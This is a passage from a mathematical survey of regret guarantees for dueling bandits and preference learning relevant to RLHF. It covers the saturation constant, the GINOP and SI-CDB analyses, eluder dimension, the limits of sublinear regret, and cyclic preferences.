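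| VACDB (Di and colleagues) | Finite arm sets, chosen in any way; slope of the link bounded below | Average, with high probability | $\kappa d\sqrt{\sum_tv_t}+\kappa^2d$ |
| FGTS.CDB (Li and colleagues) | Bradley–Terry model; smooth prior; exact sampling; $B$ constant | Average, expected | $d\sqrt T$ |
| RepMaxInP (Deb and colleagues) | Known bounded set of possible weights; same pairs in two runs with probability $1-\rho$ | Average, with high probability | $\kappa d^3\sqrt T/\rho$ |
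| Lower bound (Saha) | $T\ge d^2$ | Average | $\sqrt{dT}$ |
| Lower bound (Bengs and colleagues) | Features of length at most 1 | Weak, expected | $\sqrt{dT}$ |
| Lower bound (Bengs and colleagues) | Each feature at most 1 in size | Weak, expected | $d\sqrt T$ |
| Lower bound (Li and colleagues) | Arms fill the unit ball; $T$ at least of order $d^2$ | Average, expected | $d\sqrt T$ |

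## Proofs that account for nearly certain comparisons

Most of the upper bounds for linear rewards are proportional to $\kappa$, which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. If they lie between $-B$ and $B$, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$\kappa=e^{2B}+e^{-2B}+2.$$

Widening the range from ±1 to ±5 therefore raises $\kappa$ from 9.5 to about 22,000 and weakens these guarantees by a factor of more than 2,000. In newer proofs, $\kappa$ appears only in a term that hardly grows with $T$.

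### How little a saturated label reveals

The constant is large because nearly certain comparisons give little information about the size of the reward gap, a problem known as saturation. The slope $\sigma'(z)$ measures how much information one label gives about a gap of $z$, so estimating the gap to within a standard error of 1 takes roughly $1/\sigma'(z)$ duels. That is 4 duels for two equally good arms and about 22,000 for arms whose rewards differ by 10.

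When one arm wins nearly every duel, it is easy to tell which arm is better but hard to estimate the size of the gap between them. If two arms were equal, the probability that a given one would win ten duels in a row is less than one in a thousand, so a learner with only two arms could settle on the better one after about ten duels. The size of the gap matters once the learner uses features to apply what it has learned to other arms.

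Suppose a chatbot can give a long answer that is fully accurate or a short one that is 80% as accurate, and brevity is worth 1.6 to users. If full accuracy is worth 10, the long answer is better by 0.4. If it is worth 6, the short answer is better by 0.4. The learner could find out which case holds by comparing the long answer with an equally long but completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate answer would win one duel in 22,000 in the first case and one in 400 in the second, so distinguishing the cases would take more than 1,000 duels, each with an average regret of 3 to 5. The learner could instead compare the two good answers directly. The better one wins 60% of the time, so about a hundred duels would identify it, at an average regret of 0.2 each. The duels with low regret are also the informative ones, and the newer proofs use this.

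### Weighting each duel by its own slope

In the linear proof, $\kappa$ entered because the bound on the curvature of the loss treated every duel as if it were the least informative one possible. A sharper proof gives each duel its own weight. The information matrix becomes

$$H_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}\sigma'(z_s^\top\hat\theta_t)\,z_sz_s^\top,$$

and the radius of the matching ellipsoid doesn't contain $\kappa$. Theorists first developed this approach for logistic bandits, in which the learner offers one arm and sees a yes-or-no response, such as a click. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, applied it to linear contextual duels, although their main subject was adversaries who flip labels. The leading term of their regret bound is $dB^{3/2}\sqrt T$. At $B=5$, the factor $B^{3/2}$ is about 11, compared with 22,000 for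 $\kappa$.

The leading $\kappa$ had therefore already been removed for linear rewards when two preprints of September 2026 sought to remove it for reward functions of any form. The difficulty in both is that the elliptical potential lemma now limits the sum of the slope-weighted uncertainties, but regret depends on the unweighted ones. Converting the weighted uncertainties into unweighted ones introduces a factor of $1/\sqrt{\sigma'}$ in each round, which is 2 for a duel between equals but 148 for a duel with a gap of 10.

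### GINOP: choosing both arms at once

In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed and colleagues propose an algorithm called GINOP (Generic INformative OPtimism). The learner keeps every reward function in its class that fits the labels almost as well as the best fit, $\hat f$. For any two arms, $\omega(a,b)$ is the most that two of these functions can disagree about the reward gap. GINOP offers the pair that maximizes

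$$\hat f(a)+\hat f(b)+\omega(a,b).$$

This joint choice has the same form as the symmetric rule in VACDB, the variance-aware algorithm described earlier, although the paper presents it as a distinguishing feature. GINOP differs from VACDB in how it measures uncertainty. The paper assumes a fixed set of arms without contexts, though the steps below don't seem to depend on that.

Let $\rho_t$ be the average regret of round $t$ and $g_t$ the true reward gap between the two offered arms. Replacing $a_t$ with the best arm $a^*$ would not have raised the score, so

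$$\hat f(a^*)-\hat f(a_t)\le\omega(a_t,b_t)-\omega(a^*,b_t).$$

The same holds with $a_t$ and $b_t$ swapped. The true shortfall of $a_t$ is at most its estimated shortfall plus $\omega(a^*,a_t)$, and likewise for $b_t$. When we add the two shortfalls, the uncertainties that involve the best arm cancel, leaving $\rho_t\le\omega_t$, where $\omega_t=\omega(a_t,b_t)$.

The next step uses the fact that two nearly optimal arms must be close to each other. Neither arm is better than the best one, so the gap between them is at most the sum of their shortfalls, $|g_t|\le2\rho_t$. The slope of the logistic function is 1/4 at a gap of zero and changes at a rate of at most 1/4, hence

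$$\tfrac14\le\sigma'(g_t)+\tfrac12\rho_t .$$

An average regret of 0.1, for instance, means that the gap is at most 0.2 and the slope at least 0.247, almost the maximum. Taking square roots, multiplying by $2\omega_t$ and summing over the rounds gives

$$R_T\le\sum_t\omega_t\le2\sum_t\sqrt{\sigma'(g_t)}\,\omega_t+\sqrt2\sum_t\sqrt{\rho_t}\,\omega_t .$$

The first sum on the right contains the slope-weighted uncertainties, which for linear rewards add up to order $d\sqrt T$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the second sum is at most $\sqrt{R_T\sum_t\omega_t^2}$, and $\sum_t\omega_t^2$ is of order $\kappa d^3$. Here $\kappa$ is multiplied by the regret itself, so its effect shrinks as the learner improves. Solving the inequality for $R_T$ gives regret of order

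$$2d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3,$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The leading term matches the lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ that Li and colleagues proved. The result treats $B$ as a constant everywhere except in $\kappa$. Tracking it through the proof suggests that the leading term also grows roughly in proportion to $B$.

### The eluder dimension

Without features there is no information matrix, so proofs for general reward classes need another way to limit how often the learner can be badly wrong. The usual tool is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. A new point is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier points if two functions in the class have squared differences that sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$ on the earlier points but differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on the new one. The eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence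 in which, for some fixed $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, every point is $\varepsilon'$-independent of the points before it.

Osband and Van Roy calculate the eluder dimension for several classes in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014). For linear functions, it is about the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. If the class allows any function on 1,000 points, the dimension can be 1,000 because each point has to be tried separately.

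A counting argument connects the dimension to regret. Suppose that in every round the learner's function has a total squared error of at most $\beta$ on all earlier points. Call a round a surprise if the function is nevertheless off by more than $\varepsilon$ on the new point. If the new point depends on some set of earlier points, the function's squared error on that set must exceed $\varepsilon^2$, or else the function would itself prove the point independent. The new point can therefore depend on fewer than $\beta/\varepsilon^2$ separate sets. Now sort the surprises into groups, placing each in a group that it is independent of. No group can have more members than the dimension, $\dim$, so after $n$ surprises, at least one of them depends on $n/\dim-1$ groups or more. Combining the two facts,

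$$n\le\Big(\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\Big)\dim .$$

For example, with dimension 20 and $\beta=5$, the learner can be off by more than 0.5 in at most 420 rounds, no matter how many rounds it plays. Adding up the errors at all scales gives a total of order $\sqrt{\beta\,T\dim}$.

Applying this argument directly to choices reintroduces the curvature factor. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) give a regret bound for generalized linear models that is proportional to the ratio of the link function's steepest slope to its flattest. For the logistic function, this ratio is 2.4 at $B=1$ and about 5,500 at $B=5$.

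Measuring a function's errors by how badly it predicts the labels doesn't remove the problem either. The natural measure is excess log loss, the expected increase in log loss from using the function instead of the true one. If the true gap is 6 and the function predicts 10, the excess loss is only 0.007 per duel, so the function can make this error on a hundred duels and still look acceptable. But if the true gap is 10 and the function predicts 0, the excess loss is 0.69. So a function can fit a long history of saturated duels and then fail badly on a new one.

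Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that this is a limitation of the measure itself. For ordinary bandits, they construct generalized linear problems in which the global eluder dimension, computed from the excess loss at all scales, grows exponentially with the range of the link function's input. Any regret bound whose leading term contains that dimension therefore grows exponentially too. But the growth is slow enough that, for the logistic function, their lower bound exceeds the number of features only when reward gaps reach the hundreds. The bound is close to trivial for gaps of up to 10, so the theorem rules out a general fix but does not show that the global dimension is large for gaps of that size.

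Both September preprints change the definition. GINOP's version still measures past errors by excess loss, but multiplies the squared reward error on the new point by the slope at the true gap. In the example with a true gap of 10 and a prediction of 0, the error counts as 0.0045 instead of 0.69. For linear rewards, Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that this dimension is of order $d$, up to logarithms and a factor that grows with $B$. This holds because past excess loss then controls the same slope-weighted errors that appear in $H_t$.

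### SI-CDB: a greedy arm and an optimistic rival

The other preprint, *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, by Zhang and colleagues, allows changing contexts and chooses the arms one at a time. The learner in their algorithm, SI-CDB, first offers the arm $a_t$ that is best under the best-fitting reward function $r_1$. It then searches for a rival $b$ and a function $r$ that fits nearly as well, choosing the two together to maximize

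$$2r(b)-r_1(b)-2r(a_t).$$

When rewards are linear and the plausible weights form an ellipsoid, the rival is the arm with the highest sum of estimated reward and twice the margin of error on its comparison with $a_t$. This is close to the optimistic rule in the linear proof.

Zhang and colleagues chose the coefficients 2, −1 and −2 to make the regret analysis work. The best arm and the true reward function were also available in the search, so they can't score higher than the chosen rival $b_t$ and its function $r_2$. The greedy choice also ensures that $r_1(a^*_t)\le r_1(a_t)$. Together these facts give

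$$2\rho_t\le e_1+2e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors of $r_1$ and $r_2$ on the gap between the two arms actually offered. How well the learner knows the best arm no longer matters, except through this pair.

The proof then divides the rounds using a threshold $u$. If both errors are at most $u$, the combined regret of the two arms is at most $3u$, which also bounds the true gap. The estimated gaps are then at most $4u$, so the slope is at least $\sigma'(4u)$ and the label is informative. An eluder argument bounds the number of remaining rounds, where at least one error exceeds $u$, and each adds at most $4B$ to the regret.

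For this to work, the proof must limit the regret of both arms. If $a_t$ were the best arm and the rival were terrible, the weak regret would be zero, but the gap could be as large as $2B$ and the label would provide almost no information. Zhang and colleagues argue that a learner should therefore control both arms' regret even if only the first arm's performance matters.

For linear rewards, the sum of both arms' regrets (twice the average regret) is of order

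$$d\sqrt{BT}+\frac{d^2B^2}{\sigma'(2B)^2}.$$

Since $1/\sigma'(2B)=\kappa$, the second term contains $\kappa^2$, whereas GINOP's contains $\kappa$. The square comes from the threshold $u$, which Zhang and colleagues set to $1/\sqrt\kappa$ to keep $\kappa$ out of the dimension. This threshold is 0.32 at $B=1$ but 0.0067 at $B=5$, so at $B=5$ a round counts as accurate only if the learner knows the gap almost exactly.

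### A dispute about localization

SI-CDB's analysis relies on a localized eluder dimension from Bakhtiari and colleagues, which Ben Yahmed and colleagues criticize as vacuous. They say the localized dimension covers only a subset of functions close to the truth, so the proof must separately count the rounds in which the learner's function is outside it. For a linear model, a function in the subset must be accurate on every arm, but Bakhtiari and colleagues count only the rounds with a large error on the arm the learner plays. A learner could predict the played arms well and some unplayed arm badly in every round, and the number of uncounted rounds would then grow in proportion to $T$.

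This criticism doesn't seem to apply to the current version of *Eluder dimension*, which describes itself as a correction to a definition and the proofs that depend on it. The corrected definition localizes by restricting the size of the errors rather than the set of functions, and it considers only sequences with a threshold below some upper limit $\eta$. Zhang and colleagues use this version. Their regret bound involves only the offered pair, so they need to count only the errors on that pair.

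The corrected argument for linear rewards also shows why accuracy on unplayed arms is unnecessary. If a function fits the past comparisons but has an excess loss above some small $\omega$ on the new one, we can move it toward the truth until that loss equals $\omega$. Because the loss is convex, this does not worsen the fit to the past. The adjusted function therefore has a small excess loss on every comparison in the sequence. If $\omega$ is below $1/(4\kappa)$, its reward errors on these comparisons are less than 1, and the slopes at the true and predicted gaps differ by at most a factor of $e$. The usual linear argument then gives a dimension of order $d$ without $\kappa$.

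This step requires that every function on the line between a candidate and the truth also belongs to the class. Linear classes satisfy this, but a class of neural networks of fixed size generally does not. The theorems for general classes remain valid, but their leading terms contain a dimension that might depend on $\kappa$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues rule out this dependence for linear and kernel classes, and Zhang and colleagues for linear ones. Eluder dimensions can also be enormous even for very small neural networks.

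### When the bounds start to say something

If rewards range from $-B$ to $B$, average regret cannot exceed $2B$ per round, so a regret bound is informative only if it is below $2BT$. For 10 features, ignoring logarithms and hidden constants, GINOP's bound is $20\sqrt T+1{,}000\kappa$. The table below compares it with the older bound of $\kappa d\sqrt T$ and with SI-CDB's bound, converted to average regret.

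| | $B=1$ | $B=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$ | 9.5 | 22,000 |
| Comparisons until the older bound beats the trivial one | 2,300 | 490 million |
| Comparisons until GINOP's bound beats the trivial one | 5,500 | 2.2 million |
| Comparisons until GINOP's $\sqrt T$ term is the larger term | 230,000 | 1.2 trillion |
| Comparisons until SI-CDB's bound beats the trivial one | 2,400 | 61 billion |
| Comparisons until SI-CDB's $\sqrt T$ term is the larger term | 820,000 | $3\times10^{21}$ |

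At $B=5$, GINOP's bound becomes informative about 220 times sooner than the older one. At $B=1$, it takes longer to become informative and is lower than the older bound only after about 16,000 comparisons. At $B=5$, GINOP's bound is mostly the constant $\kappa d^3$ until 1.2 trillion comparisons, after which the $\sqrt T$ term, which both preprints emphasize, is larger. The comparison between GINOP and SI-CDB is rougher, because SI-CDB's bound includes the powers of $B$ that GINOP's leaves out.

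Including the omitted constants would raise all these figures, probably by a lot. With constants and logarithms included, the linear bound derived earlier became informative at $B=1$ after about 300,000 rounds, rather than 2,300. The constants in GINOP's proof multiply to well over 1,000 in the leading term alone. Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran their simulations for 2,000 rounds, so their theorem doesn't guarantee the low regret they observed.

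A learner may need far fewer than two million comparisons, because an upper bound limits the worst case that the proof can't exclude and doesn't predict what will happen. With two arms, one feature and a gap of 10, the constant term alone is 22,000. But ten straight wins are enough to identify the better arm, and at an average regret of 5 per duel, the learner's total regret would be about 50.

### Are preferences as good as direct rewards?

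Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from directly observed rewards. This is a fair reading for the leading term, since the rate for linear bandits with observed rewards is also $d\sqrt T$. The constants depend on how noisy the observed rewards are. Near a gap of zero, one label gives about as much information as a direct measurement of the gap with a standard error of 2.

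Duels even have an advantage over yes-or-no ratings of single arms. If 99% of users approve of the best answer, their ratings are saturated, and the factor in front of $d\sqrt T$ would be about 10 on the latent-reward scale. With duels, the factor stays at 2, because the best arm's gap to itself is zero however good the arm is.

As far as the proofs show, the claim doesn't hold for the early phase. If the learner observes rewards with noise of constant size, large reward gaps are as easy to measure as small ones, and the regret bound has no $\kappa$ term. By the same rough estimate, with 10 features and $B=5$, that bound falls below the trivial one almost immediately, while GINOP's bound takes 2.2 million comparisons to do so.

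Neither preprint shows that learning from preferences must incur this much early regret, since the matching lower bound concerns only the $d\sqrt T$ term. Zhang and colleagues give some reason to think that the regret could be lower by pointing to SE-POPO, an algorithm for training language models. It repeatedly updates the policy that supplies the comparison responses, and its reward guarantee grows only polynomially with $B$.

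## What sublinear regret does and does not establish

Sublinear regret, whether average or weak, does not guarantee that a dueling bandit learner will eventually find the best arm and offer only that arm, although something close to this holds for average regret. Papers on dueling bandits often treat a sublinear regret bound as such a guarantee. Verma and colleagues make this claim for both measures, writing that a policy with sublinear regret "will eventually find the best arm". Ben Yahmed and colleagues say nearly the same about both measures in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*.

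### Errors that never stop

A learner with sublinear regret can keep making errors forever. Suppose it compares the best answer with itself in every round except rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it compares the worst answer with itself and incurs a regret of 1. By round $T$ it has made at most $\sqrt T$ errors, so its regret is of order $\sqrt T$. It makes 100 errors in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million. Only the share of bad rounds tends to zero, falling from 1% to 0.1% between those two points. Since both arms are the same in every round, weak regret equals average regret, and the example works for either.

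Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning. For any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, some algorithm satisfies the bound on some problem and still makes infinitely many errors. They point out that an algorithm with optimal regret could give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients.

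A regret bound limits how many bad rounds there can be. If $R_T\le C\sqrt T$, at most $C\sqrt T/\varepsilon$ rounds have regret above $\varepsilon$. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, that is at most 2,000 of the first 10,000 rounds and 20,000 of the first million. The bound does not determine when these rounds occur or which users they affect.

To guarantee sublinear expected regret on every problem, a learner has to keep making occasional errors. If answer A has beaten answer B many times and the learner then offers only A against itself, it gets no further information. There is a small probability that the early labels were misleading and B is actually better, in which case regret grows in proportion to $T$ from then on. The learner therefore has to keep trying B occasionally, however long it runs. Dann and colleagues prove this for ordinary bandits with two arms, and the same argument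 applies to duels.

They propose a stronger guarantee called uniform-PAC ("probably approximately correct"). It requires that, with high probability, the number of rounds with regret above $\varepsilon$ stays below a fixed polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once. The learner that errs at every square number does not meet this requirement. A learner that meets it converges to the best policy with high probability, and if the polynomial is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, its regret is also of order $\sqrt T$. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) shows that algorithms with this guarantee exist for large problems too.

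Even a uniform-PAC learner could make a severe error in round one billion. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds the regret of every round by a function that shrinks over time, at best like $1/\sqrt t$. For a fixed, finite set of arms, the paper shows that algorithms that permanently eliminate bad arms can achieve this rate, but optimistic algorithms cannot. The proof concerns ordinary bandits, but it gives some reason to doubt that the optimistic rules for duels would do better.

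### Zero weak regret without learning

The learner described earlier, which always shows the best answer next to the worst, has zero weak regret but linear average regret. It doesn't need to identify which of the two is better. If there are only two candidates, showing both in every round guarantees zero weak regret without using any labels. Low weak regret is therefore evidence that the learner showed users a good option, but not that it could have picked that option for them.

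Chen and Frazier's WS-W is one of the published algorithms that behave like this. The winner of each set of duels stays on to face a new challenger. For $N$ arms with a consistent ranking, its expected weak regret never exceeds order $N\log N$. But the best arm keeps meeting inferior challengers, so average regret grows linearly.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, count only the regret of the first response in each pair, arguing that users take the response they prefer and lose nothing from the other. Their algorithm draws the second response uniformly at random from all the candidates in every round. Anyone who has to read both responses would keep seeing random answers, and the regret bound doesn't include the regret of those answers.

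### What the rate means in labels

Regret of order $T/\log T$ is also sublinear, so a developer needs to know the rate. If the bound is $d\sqrt T$, with $d = 10$ features and all constants equal to 1, regret per round is at most 0.1 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.01 after 1,000,000. Each further tenfold reduction in this bound requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with a reward 0.1 below that of the best answer still wins 47.5% of duels against it, and one with a reward 0.01 below wins 49.75%. If the shortfall is spread evenly, few users would notice the improvement from the last 990,000 labels.

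Larger feature vectors make the rate much less useful. With 1,000 features, the same formula gives a regret of 0.1 per round only after 100 million comparisons. Ji and colleagues mention that developers fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, on a dataset of 62,000 comparisons. With 1,000 features and that many comparisons, the formula gives a regret of 4 per round, twice the largest possible value if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

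### From a learning run to a final policy

A regret bound covers the choices made during learning, but a developer usually wants one policy to release afterwards. If contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a simple conversion turns the bound into a guarantee for a single policy.

Let $\pi_t$ be the rule that the learner follows in round $t$, before it sees the context. If the learner offers two arms, $\pi_t$ picks one of them by a coin toss. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy on a fresh context, and $V^*$ the value of always choosing the best arm. The context in round $t$ is independent of the earlier data that produced $\pi_t$, so the expected average regret of that round is exactly the expected value of $V^*-V(\pi_t)$. Now draw a round $J$ uniformly from 1 to $T$ and release $\pi_J$. Its expected shortfall is

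$$\mathbb E\big[V^*-V(\pi_J)\big]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\big[V^*-V(\pi_t)\big]=\frac{\mathbb E[R_T]}{T}.$$

With 10 features and 10,000 comparisons, the expected shortfall is at most 0.1 under the bound above. Weak regret doesn't convert in this way, because the developer would have to know which of the two arms was better.

Drawing the policy at random matters because the last policy can be a bad one. The learner that errs at every square number errs in round 10,000, so a developer who stops there and releases the last policy releases a bad one, while a random draw picks a bad one with a probability of only 1%. The guarantee also bounds only the expected shortfall, and an expected shortfall of 0.1 is compatible with a 10% chance of a shortfall of 1. Drawing several policies and comparing them on fresh labels would reduce this risk.

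The conversion fails if the released policy faces different contexts. Suppose 1% of the training prompts are medical, and the learner has regret 1 on each of them and 0 on the rest. Its average regret per round is 0.01. If a hospital then uses the policy only for medical questions, the average shortfall is 1. In general, if some prompts are up to $w$ times as common in deployment as in training, the guarantee weakens by a factor of $w$. There is no guarantee for prompts that never occurred in training.

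It also fails if contexts aren't independent, even though some regret bounds hold for any sequence of contexts. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, judge the final policy by its worst context and let an adversary choose each round's candidates. They prove that for every algorithm there is a problem with two features on which the shortfall stays above a constant, however large $T$ is. This could happen if the answers to every prompt but the last differ only in length, and the answers to the last prompt differ only in accuracy. The learner then gets at most one label about accuracy, and the cumulative regret includes its failure on the last prompt as a single bad round.

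### Live users and paid annotators

Simple regret is how far the learner's final recommendation falls short of the best option, regardless of what the learner tried along the way. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use two trials to explain how it differs from cumulative regret. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the wrong treatment suffers, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A company testing formulas for a skin cream cares only about the formula it ends up selling, so simple regret is the right measure.

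Minimizing cumulative regret can conflict with minimizing simple regret. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of ordinary arms, a smaller guaranteed cumulative regret forces a larger simple regret on some problems. If cumulative regret grows like $\log T$, simple regret can fall only polynomially in $T$, whereas trying all the arms equally often makes it fall exponentially. This result applies to long runs. They also found that algorithms built for low cumulative regret can give better recommendations when $T$ is small or moderate.

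*Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Li, Ratliff and colleagues, 2022) gives a contextual example with $m$ equally common prompts, each with a standard and an unusual answer. The standard answer is better by $\Delta$ for every prompt except one, and the learner has to find the exception. Ruling out a prompt takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tries of its unusual answer, each at a regret of $\Delta$, so ruling out all of them adds about $m/\Delta$ regret. A learner that must keep its regret below order $\sqrt T$ at all times can't do this until $T$ reaches about $m^2/\Delta^2$. A learner that is free to explore needs only about $m/\Delta^2$ rounds. For 1,000 prompts and $\Delta=1$, the paper's formulas give about 145,000 rounds for the low-regret learner and 6,900 for the other, ignoring constants. The example uses directly observed rewards, but a duel between the two answers to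 each prompt would incur similar average regret.

For linear rewards, however, exploring freely doesn't improve the worst-case rate. A cumulative regret of $d\sqrt T$ converts to a final shortfall of order $d/\sqrt T$. Scheid and colleagues prove that no way of selecting pairs from a known pool can guarantee a shortfall of lower order for the worst prompt in that pool.

Their method achieves this rate even though it chooses all the pairs before seeing any labels. It divides the $T$ labels among the available pairs to minimize the largest uncertainty in any comparison. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a classical result on experimental design, shows that every comparison's uncertainty can be reduced to about $\sqrt{d/T}$. Multiplying this by the ellipsoid's radius, which is of order $\sqrt d$, gives $d/\sqrt T$. The constants in their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 18,000,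 so the method is optimal only in its rate.

This approach suits paid annotators who compare responses before release. Scheid and colleagues argue that rating two bad responses harms nobody, and that waiting for each label before choosing the next pair is impractical. The claim about harm seems right for ordinary mistakes but is less convincing for violent or abusive responses. A learner that minimizes average regret would eventually spend the annotation budget comparing the best answer with itself, so the sensible target is low simple regret for a given number of labels. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, note that the number of labels counts every comparison equally, whereas regret depends on which arms the learner compares.

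Average regret is the better measure for live users who read both answers, while weak regret is enough for those who ignore the worse one. Many products would show most users one answer and only a few users a pair. The regret of the single answer then matters most, so the measure Ji and colleagues use fits well.

A company that serves live users and pays for labels has to limit both its regret and the number of labels it buys. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, treat these as separate quantities because their learner acts in every round but requests a comparison only in some.

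### Easy problems and unlucky runs

A bound of order $d\sqrt T$ covers the hardest problems, in which many arms are almost as good as the best. If every inferior arm is worse than the best by at least $\Delta$ in every context, regret can be much lower. The linear proof needs only one more step to show this. The average regret of a round is then either zero or at least $\Delta/2$, so it is at most $2/\Delta$ times its own square. For a greedy arm and an optimistic rival it is also at most $\tfrac32\beta w_t$, hence

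$$R_T\le\frac{2}{\Delta}\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\frac32\beta w_t\Big)^2=\frac{9\beta^2}{2\Delta}\sum_{t=1}^Tw_t^2 .$$

The sum of squared uncertainties and $\beta^2$ are both of order $d$, so regret is of order $d^2/\Delta$, ignoring $\kappa$ and logarithms. This is lower than $d\sqrt T$ once $T$ exceeds $d^2/\Delta^2$. With 10 features, this threshold is 10,000 rounds if $\Delta=0.1$ and 100 million if $\Delta=0.001$.

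The usual reading of sublinear regret is correct if there is a minimum gap $\Delta$ and the regret bound stops growing. Ji and colleagues prove such a bound, of order $d^2/\Delta$, for the first response in each pair. Each error adds at least $\Delta$ to the regret, so with high probability there are at most about $d^2/\Delta^2$ errors, after which the first response is always the best one. The developer has to know $\Delta$ to set up Ji and colleagues' algorithm, but not the one by Sekhari and colleagues.

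For language models, though, a useful minimum gap seems unlikely, because $\Delta$ is the smallest gap over all prompts and two answers may differ only by a comma. Scheid and colleagues reject best-arm identification as a goal because rewards can be arbitrarily close together. Under that goal, choosing the slightly worse of two near-identical answers is a mistake, but it adds almost nothing to regret.

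Bounds also differ in whether they hold with high probability or in expectation. Suppose that with probability 0.05 a learner settles on a wrong arm and has a regret of 1 in every round, and that otherwise its total regret is at most $10\sqrt T$. The learner satisfies a bound of $10\sqrt T$ with 95% probability, but its expected regret is at least $0.05T$, which is larger than $10\sqrt T$ after 40,000 rounds and five times as large after a million. Dann and colleagues prove that expected regret can grow linearly in this way under any high-probability bound whose failure probability is fixed.

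The standard remedy is to set the failure probability to $1/T$. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that the possibility of failure then adds only a constant to expected regret, because regret under a failure is at most order $T$. This usually means fixing $T$ in advance, and it somewhat widens the margins of error.

A bound on expected regret doesn't show how much regret varies between runs. Someone who runs thousands of small recommendation systems can rely on the average, but a developer who trains one large model has only one run, so a high-probability bound is more informative.

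### What the benchmark leaves out

Regret compares the learner with the best available arm. If all five candidate answers to a medical question are wrong, choosing the least bad one has zero regret. Scheid and colleagues describe the usual RLHF procedure, in which the initial model generates between one and a few dozen responses to each prompt. The benchmark therefore excludes good answers that this model would almost never produce, and it includes declining to answer only if the model generates a refusal.

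The benchmark also depends only on the preferences of the person who compares the answers. If someone asks for a letter to trick a relative out of money, they will prefer the more persuasive letter, and a learner that provides it has no regret, because the relative's loss isn't part of the calculation. Users can also prefer answers that are worse for them.

Finally, total regret doesn't show how the regret is distributed. A total of 10,000 over a million rounds could mean that every answer is 0.01 worse than the best, which hardly anyone would notice. It could also mean that the learner gives the worst possible answer, with a regret of 2, to every question on a topic that makes up 0.5% of prompts. Dann and colleagues make the same point about drug treatment, where regret doesn't distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects.

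Saturation makes this problem worse. A dull answer and one that recommends a lethal dose both lose to a good answer almost every time, so a learner could rank all three correctly and still greatly underestimate the danger.

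## Proofs when no fixed reward explains the choices

The guarantees so far assume that every arm has a fixed latent reward, that the learner's function class contains the true reward function, and that no labels are false. But preferences can form a cycle that no reward function fits, some labels can be false, and people can care about things that the features leave out. Proofs exist for all of these cases, but some compare the learner with a different benchmark, and others allow regret to grow faster.

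### When no arm is best

Suppose ten users rank three answers from best to worst. Four rank them A, B, C, four rank them C, A, B, and two rank them B, C, A. If the system shows each pair to a randomly chosen user, A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. A latent reward would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A, which is impossible. As Dudík and colleagues point out, a population can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do.

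Policies can form a cycle even when each prompt has a latent reward. The example above also works with ten equally common prompts in place of the ten users and three policies in place of the three answers. If the better policy wins almost surely on each prompt, the policies beat one another with the same probabilities as the answers did. The cycle matters if the learner has no policy that gives the best answer to every prompt.

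Without a latent reward, "best" needs a new definition, and the literature mainly uses three. One is the Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm with probability above one half. The example has no Condorcet winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) mentions that the web-search dataset MSLR-WEB10k has none either.

The Borda winner is the arm with the highest Borda score, which is its average probability of beating the other arms. A von Neumann winner is a randomized choice of arm that no arm beats on average. Both always exist:

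| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score | Share in the von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.5 | 60% |

To compute the von Neumann winner, let $P(a,b)$ be twice the probability that $a$ beats $b$, minus one, so that it is 1 if $a$ always wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if $b$ always wins. Here $P(A,B)=0.6$ and $P(B,C)=P(C,A)=0.2$. A mix with shares $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$ ties with all three arms if

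$$0.2\,w_C=0.6\,w_B,\qquad 0.6\,w_A=0.2\,w_C,\qquad 0.2\,w_B=0.2\,w_A .$$

So $w_A=w_B$ and $w_C=3w_A$, which gives shares of 20%, 20% and 60%.

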